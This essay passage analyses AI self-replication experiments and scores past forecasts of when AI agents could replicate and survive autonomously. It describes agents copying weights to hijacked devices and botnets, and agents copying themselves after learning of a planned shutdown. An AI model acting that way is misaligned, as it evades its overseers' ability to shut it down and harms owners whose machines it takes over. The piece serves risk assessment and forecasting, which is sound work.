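A second objection is that copying a model is conspicuous. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, so moving them in half an hour means sending 66 megabytes per second, and the new copy then keeps expensive GPUs busy. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could see these signs, but reply that companies working with AI routinely move large models, that their agents used several different transfer methods, and that a new copy appears within an hour, while the median company takes ten days to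 detect an intrusion.

The ten-day figure covers all intrusions, including quiet ones, so it may overstate how long an intruder that takes over somebody's GPUs would go undetected. An owner who uses those GPUs would probably notice the slowdown much sooner. The reply is more convincing for machines that nobody is using.

Another problem is that the controlling model sometimes didn't run on the simulated devices. GLM-5.2 was too large for them, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device. Tom's Hardware correctly concludes that Anthropic hasn't shown that a small model can replicate on its own across consumer hardware. This weakens Zhou and Freeman's warning that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off, because switching off one server would have stopped the spread in their own test.

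GLM-5.2 also takes up more than a terabyte. The TV boxes have at most 4 GB of memory each, so holding one copy would take at least 250 boxes. Zhou and Freeman accept that the smallest model able to do the whole job is still too large for the devices, though they project that small models will be capable enough by the end of 2026.

The same objection applies to Palisade's best result, Opus 4.6's 81% success rate at installing a different model. Opus 4.6 ran on Anthropic's servers throughout, and Anthropic could have closed the account. The best success rate for an agent that copied itself was 33%.

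A final objection is that all the agents were following instructions. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* made this point about an earlier Fudan paper, in which two models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. In the later paper, the Fudan group reports cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. The researchers designed the situation to test whether this could happen, so it is weak evidence about how often it would happen elsewhere. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. The objection therefore applies only to predictions that agents will escape by themselves.

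### A route that needs no account

An agent that takes over other people's computers needs no bank account, identity check or monthly payment, so being bad at handling them doesn't hold it back. The last skill such an agent needs to develop may well be a specialist one, such as getting past real defences or running a capable model on weak hardware. This is the most serious problem the copying experiments raise for the strong version of the claim.

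An intruder may not need much everyday skill to stay in place either. Ordinary botnet software can't work out why something has gone wrong, yet Kimwolf grew to millions of devices, partly because losing one device makes little difference to a network that size. But botnets have human operators who can keep them running, and an AI model spread over 15 boxes is more fragile than ordinary malware. If each box has a 1% chance of being unplugged on any given day, the group has a 14% chance of losing at least one box each day. It would then last about a week unless it did the ordinary upkeep of noticing the loss and finding a replacement.

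Such a group would also be too slow for most other work. At 0.39 tokens per second, it could write only about 230 tokens before a ten-minute confirmation code expired. According to Centrum.cz, a fleet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies, but together they would produce at most as much output as about 40 high-end data-centre GPUs.

Defenders can also clear infections faster than a slow replicator spreads. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers infected by an earlier botnet, Mirai, they cleared 92% of the infections in 14 days. At a constant pace, this halves the number of infected devices about every four days. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to take days to double, so the outcome could depend on how quickly providers act.

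Data centres would offer far more computing power, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that Anthropic's experiments didn't show agents replicating through commercial ones. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they are unsure what form replication will take. Besides slow spread across cheap devices, they mention a skilled hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that scams people for computing credits. The hacking model wouldn't need its own account, but the scammer would need one to spend its credits and would have to keep it open while its victims complained.

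## How forecasts of autonomous replication fared

Since 2023, people have been forecasting when AI systems will be able to copy themselves and survive, but they haven't always meant the same thing. Some meant a program that can copy itself to another computer when told to, while others meant one that can earn enough to cover its expenses for months. A forecast can be scored only if it gives a date, an event and a way to tell whether the event has happened. Most published forecasts lack at least one of these, usually the last.

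### Forecasts about surviving in the wild

The best-known early statement is ARC Evals' 2023 warning, in which Kinniment and colleagues would not rule out autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in the next generation of models unless someone tested those models partway through training. The warning gave no probability, so it can be judged only as advice, not as a forecast, and the advice was sound. The best models of spring 2025 still failed RepliBench's identity check and struggled to keep copies running, so ARA did not arrive with that generation. But success rates on AISI's component tests had risen more than tenfold by summer 2025, and a developer who relied on the 2023 results would have been badly out of date.

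In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed ASL-4, a future level in Anthropic's safety policy, on the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. According to a copy of the transcript posted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he said that in terms of autonomy, models at this level would be "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild". When Klein asked him to guess a date, he said that ASL-4 "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028".

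Amodei's claim was weaker than saying that models would survive in the wild by 2025. He said "could", and he was talking about models that were close to being able to survive there. His dates were also for the level as a whole, which a model might instead reach by greatly strengthening a hostile state's military. The range runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast can't have failed yet. It may never be scored, because Anthropic has since dropped replication from its thresholds, leaving nobody responsible for deciding when a model is "pretty close".

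Metaculus is a website where people submit forecasts, which are scored once the answer is known. Its question *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) opened in September 2024 and drew only two forecasters. Their combined median was 5 November 2026, with a 25% chance of a date before December 2025 and a 25% chance of one after mid-October 2027. If the question means an agent that supports itself, none had appeared by the median date, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast because half the probability lay after that date. If it means copying on instruction, the Fudan group's first paper met the condition in December 2024, and the median forecast was almost two years late.

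AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is more specific about the skills involved. In the entry for January 2027, a company's safety team finds that its newest model might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped. The model could break into AI servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but the scenario leaves open how well it would manage over the following weeks, when it would have most need of everyday skills. The forecast isn't due until next year. When the project graded its 2025 predictions, it found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held throughout, the events of January 2027 would happen around December 2027.

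The most recent forecast has the earliest deadline. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance in their simplified replication tests by the end of the year, if they kept improving at their historical rate. They expected that small models able to carry their own weights from device to device might be possible soon after. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, describes the projection as small models being able "to autonomously replicate by the end of 2026". It mentions the simplified tests, but not in the projection itself. If a small model passes Anthropic's test in December, that will confirm the original forecast but not the newspaper's version.

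### Forecasts about the necessary skills

Other forecasts concern the abilities an agent would need to replicate on its own. In late 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment-processing website from scratch without help, and at least a 50% chance that one could download and fine-tune a large language model without help. No agent completed either of the two hardest tasks in ARC Evals' pilot, one of which was fine-tuning a model.

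Amodei also told Klein when he expected agents to work well. Software projects and birthday parties both involve chains of 20 or 30 actions, he said, so an agent needs something like 99.9% accuracy on each step. At that accuracy, an agent gets through 30 steps without a mistake 97% of the time, compared with 74% at 99% accuracy. He guessed that agents would need one to four more generations of models, or 3 to 24 months, a range that ends in April 2026.

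Metaculus also asked when the press would report that OpenAI believed it had agents that reliably carry out tasks over several days (*When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks*, 2024). The one person who answered gave a median of May 2025.

A question about earning money drew more forecasters. In *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"*, Spirit59 asked whether, before 2030, an AI system would turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. In October 2024, the 57 forecasters put the chance at 13%. A self-supporting agent doesn't need a tenfold return, only enough to pay its bills, so that low probability is weak evidence about survival. But an agent that succeeded would show that earning money was no longer the barrier.

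The outcomes below are as of late November 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | Skill treated as decisive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | Can't rule out ARA in the next generation | General ability, from more effective computing power | No probability to score; no sign of ARA in the models of 2025 |
| AI Impacts survey, late 2023 | At least 50% chance by 2028 that AI can fine-tune a language model unaided | Expert skill | Probably reached early; no agreed test |
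| Amodei, April 2024 | Agents work well on chains of 20 to 30 actions within 3 to 24 months | Accuracy on each step | Largely right for coding, too early for everyday errands |
| Amodei, April 2024 | ASL-4, which includes models close to surviving in the wild, between 2025 and 2028 | Not stated | Open; the company dropped this threshold |
| One Metaculus forecaster, August 2024 | Reports by May 2025 that OpenAI thinks its agents reliably do tasks lasting days | Reliability over days | Too early |
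| Two Metaculus forecasters, September 2024 | First self-replicating model by November 2026 | Not stated | Late or early, depending on the definition |
| 57 Metaculus forecasters, October 2024 | 13% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million before 2030 | Business skill | Open |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Agents unreliable in mid-2025, but scoring 65% on the OSWorld computer-use test | Everyday reliability | Right about unreliability; score about five months early |
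| AI 2027, April 2025 | A model that might survive outside its company by January 2027 | Hacking and avoiding detection | Not yet due |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Small models match GLM-5.2 in a simplified test by the end of 2026 | Joining technical steps without mistakes | Not yet due |

None of these is a scored forecast of full ARA. The only question directly about its date had two forecasters, and nobody appears to have asked a large group of experts when an agent will be able to support itself. So any verdict on how well forecasters have done on ARA depends on partial forecasts and on judgment about what they meant.

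### Forecasts that came too early

OpenAI's own figures show how far the forecast of May 2025 missed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) covers a report that OpenAI published on 18 November. In October 2026, the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is well short of reliable, even on tasks shorter than a day. A forecaster who expected agents to do dependable work for days in 2025 was therefore wrong about the agents. However, the question depends only on what the press says OpenAI thinks, and OpenAI might have claimed to have such agents anyway.

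On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that the technology had advanced over the previous three years about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He described this progress in a common way, as a move from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then towards PhD-level and professional work, with code further ahead. This is a reasonable summary of models' academic ability, but it would be a misleading guide to whether agents could survive on their own, because a smart high-school student can already keep a phone contract going for a year. If everyday competence came with academic competence, agents would have had it long before Andon Labs' Luna got its shop's staff rota wrong.

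In 2024, Klein suggested to Amodei that software gives quick feedback and a child's birthday party doesn't. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster than agents that have to deal with the real world or find out what people want. He thought the distinction was a good guide to what would happen in one to two years and what would take three to four. This may be the best forecast in the record on everyday skills. By April 2026, when the two years ended, agents could do long pieces of software work, but in June the best agent fully completed only about a fifth of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

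AI 2027 is a useful comparison because it allowed for agents' weakness at everyday tasks. It describes agents of mid-2025 that impress in selected examples but are unreliable in practice and sometimes bungle ordinary errands, which was a fair description of the year. Its forecast for the OSWorld benchmark was less accurate, because progress came later than it predicted. The scenario put the best agents at 65% by the middle of 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% at the end of September and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65% in November.

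### Forecasts that came too late

The opposite mistake is to see an agent click the wrong button forty times and conclude that agents will make such errors for years. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey leaned this way, judging it about as likely as not that unaided fine-tuning would take until 2028 or longer. By October 2026, according to Infobae, OpenAI's agents were completing, without help, 35% of the training launches researchers gave them. Launching a training run at OpenAI is probably harder than fine-tuning a small public model, although the survey's milestone has no official test.

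Scores on agent benchmarks rose quickly over the same years. AISI reports that the best models completed under 5% of software tasks lasting an hour or more in late 2023, and over 40% by mid-2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which an agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

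Even extrapolating the measured trend in 2025 would have underestimated progress. METR measured a time horizon of 110 minutes for o3, which would have grown to about six hours a year later if it had doubled every seven months. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was at least 16 hours, which implies a doubling time of four months or less. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between, but it is hard to attribute a nearly threefold difference to that change alone.

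Scaffolds are one reason why people underestimate agents. AISI used a standard test of software repairs to compare models running on a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised average success by almost 40%, and had narrowed by AISI's latest tests. Kinniment and colleagues had already advised forecasters to consider the strongest agent that anyone might build from a model, including one with better scaffolding and further training. Someone who dismisses a model after trying it in a chat window has tested something much weaker than that agent.

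The steep rise in scores can also lead to forecasts that are too early. A straight line through AISI's replication scores for early 2023 and summer 2025 reaches 100% in spring 2027. AISI says that its report should not be read as a forecast, and this line would be a poor one because the average could rise for years without any model passing an identity check.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy has made the best argument that reliability will come slowly. He was a founding member of OpenAI and later led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that getting from a demonstration to a product is a "march of nines". A demonstration works 90% of the time, which is the first nine. The next nines are 99%, 99.9% and so on, and each takes about as much work as the one before. In about five years at Tesla, his team got through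 perhaps two or three nines. He expected useful agents to take about a decade, because they still lacked several things, such as the ability to keep learning from experience.

The argument gives a mixed forecast for an agent's accounts. In an earlier example, an agent that mishandled one notice in 20 had a 29% chance of keeping an account open for a year. One more nine would cut its mistakes to one in 200 and raise that chance to 89%. At Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, this would take about two years, which is slow compared with progress on AI benchmarks but much sooner than a decade. An agent that also depends on several other accounts, a working server and customers would need more nines.

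The usual reply to Karpathy is that measured time horizons are growing exponentially, but this is compatible with his claim. If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, an agent's failure rate falls by a factor of ten at regular intervals, which is exponential improvement. The dispute is over the length of the interval. If an agent's hazard rate is constant within a task, doubling its time horizon roughly halves its failure rate on short tasks, so a tenfold cut takes 3.3 doublings. A nine therefore takes about 23 months at seven months per doubling, which is within Karpathy's range for Tesla, or 13 months at four months per doubling.

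OpenAI's new figures make it possible to check which pace applies to ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. Infobae reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Assuming a constant hazard, both increases imply that the horizon nearly doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about 7.5 months. The slower pace therefore looks closer to the truth for real research jobs.

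| If horizons keep doubling every | 90% success on tasks of two to four hours | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| 4 months | Autumn 2027 | Late 2028 |

The dates are rough. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. A falling hazard, or the slow gains in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, would push the dates back. But the table still shows how much a forecast depends on the doubling time, and that Karpathy's forecast of a decade would require progress to slow considerably.

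His analogy may also set too high a standard for an agent that only has to survive. A car that makes one fatal mistake in a thousand trips is unacceptable, but a population of copies can lose most of its members and still grow. The nines of reliability are a better guide to a single agent with one bank account than to software spreading across thousands of poorly protected devices.

### Did forecasters overlook everyday skills?

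The most prominent forecasters took everyday skills into account, though some others probably forgot about them. ARC Evals made recognising failure part of its definition of ARA. Amodei worked from accuracy per step and expected agents in the real world to lag, and AI 2027 described agents that bungled errands. Where these forecasts missed, they misjudged the pace, which supports the claim about everyday skills less than an oversight would have.

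In new data from OpenAI, reported by Infobae, agents working without help completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that runs a finished model. Monitoring a training run is similar to what an agent would have to do to look after its own server, since both involve watching a long process and noticing when something goes wrong. Training software reports its progress in precise numbers, so monitoring it is easier than noticing that a customer has stopped replying. Still, a forecaster who assumed that agents would master coding before routine monitoring would have been wrong about these two tasks.

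Vague definitions explain more of the disagreement about autonomous replication than any skill does. The Fudan group announced in December 2024 that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* explains that the group counted a running copy on a separate filesystem as replication, a criterion that models weaker than the leading ones met. Two years later, Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* paraphrased Anthropic as saying that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists. Both claims can be true, because a copy that runs for a minute is very different from one that nobody can stop. In Bonifacic (2026), *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech disputes whether Anthropic's result deserves the term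 "self-replicating" and notes that the break-in was trivial. Chris Canal, who evaluates AI systems, says in the same article that he would have guessed summer 2027. Without agreement on what event he was forecasting, it's impossible to tell whether his guess was too late.

Forecasts of autonomous replication in the wild can also be wrong because agents that are capable of it may not do it. No published test has had an agent cover its own costs, maintain its accounts and copy itself for months without help, so nobody has seen one attempt the whole job and fail. Agents have also rarely had a reason to try on their own. A warning like ARC Evals' can therefore look mistaken even if it was right about ability. The lack of attempts doesn't excuse a forecast about ability, such as the one for May 2025, because OpenAI's agents attempt long tasks every day.

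Safeguards have a similar effect. When a commercial model refuses to copy itself, or a company closes a suspicious account, replication is delayed, but what the model could do for a determined user stays the same. This matters most for forecasts that rely on the leading commercial models. AISI, using external data, estimates that open models trail these by four to eight months, so a forecaster could estimate when safeguards will stop mattering by adding that gap to the date a commercial model becomes capable of replication. Zhou and Freeman's projection for small models is partly a forecast of this kind.

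Forecasters have examined cost less than any other explanation. Infobae reports that in October the average OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, running the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day. That is roughly $420 per agent working day. List prices include a profit margin, and researchers at a company with plenty of computing power have little reason to be frugal. But an agent that spent at this rate would have to win good freelance projects nearly every day. None of the forecasts in the table includes a spending limit, so an agent that survived only by using up somebody's savings might count as a success.

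Overconfidence about how fast agents would become reliable explains the early misses better than neglect of everyday skills does. Amodei predicted that everyday skills would lag, so neglect doesn't explain the errand half of his forecast, and it can't explain the Metaculus question at all. The remaining forecasts can't be scored because their wording is imprecise.

### A question that could be scored

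Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that Palisade's researchers told the models to replicate and chose their targets. A question that asks only whether an AI system "can self-replicate" doesn't say whether such a result counts. A better one would read like this:

> Before 1 January 2029, will an independent evaluator report that one AI system succeeded in at least 16 of 20 separate runs of the following test? The system starts each run with $1,000, one email account and one bank account. To succeed, it must keep itself running for 90 days, set up a successor that is still running at the end, and finish with at least $1,000, without human help beyond the help listed in advance.

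Each part of the question closes off an argument about the result.

- **Success rate.** A single success among hundreds of attempts would not count. The bar of 16 runs in 20 is strict. A system with a true success rate of 90% would clear it 96% of the time, one with 80% would do so 63% of the time, and one that succeeded half the time would almost never pass. Refusals count as failures, and the evaluator reports them separately, so that readers can see whether the system couldn't do the job or wouldn't.
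- **Duration.** Ninety days includes three monthly bills and several unexpected notices. It is also longer than the starting money lasts. A rented GPU at $1 to $2 an hour would use up $1,000 in three to six weeks, so the agent has to earn.
- **Resources supplied.** The evaluator opens the accounts in its own name, with the consent of the companies involved, and can close them or switch off any server at any time. The agent pays for all the computing it uses, including the computing that runs its model. It must also finish with as much money as it started with, so that it can't pass by sitting idle on a cheap server.
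- **Human help.** The evaluator may answer a bank's legal questions about who owns the account. Customers may talk to the agent as customers. Nobody may remind it of a deadline, correct a mistake or restart it, and a run in which somebody does so counts as a failure. So does a run in which the agent breaks the law. The evaluator checks bank statements and servers directly and doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

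With those details fixed, a forecaster can start to estimate the answer. Suppose that two notices a month need a correct response and that each mishandled one ends the run. An agent that gets one in twenty wrong survives 90 days 74% of the time and would meet the threshold of 16 successful runs in 20 only about 36% of the time, even if nothing else went wrong. To reach an 80% survival rate, it could mishandle only about one notice in 27, or one in 108 if the question asked for a full year. Extending the duration from three months to twelve therefore requires an error rate one quarter as high, an improvement of a little over half of one of Karpathy's nines.

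No result published by late November 2026 comes close to answering this question with a yes. The copying experiments did not require the AI to pay any bills, and Luna's shop depends on the company behind it.

An organiser could also ask the same forecasters this question twice, once as worded above and once with no bank account supplied, to make a comparison that the existing forecasts don't allow. If they gave a 30% chance to the first and 5% to the second, they would expect identity checks to be the main thing stopping such an agent. If they gave 5% to both, they would expect the agent to fail for some other reason, such as losing customers or forgetting a bill, and companies that tightened their identity checks would be guarding against a problem that did not yet exist.
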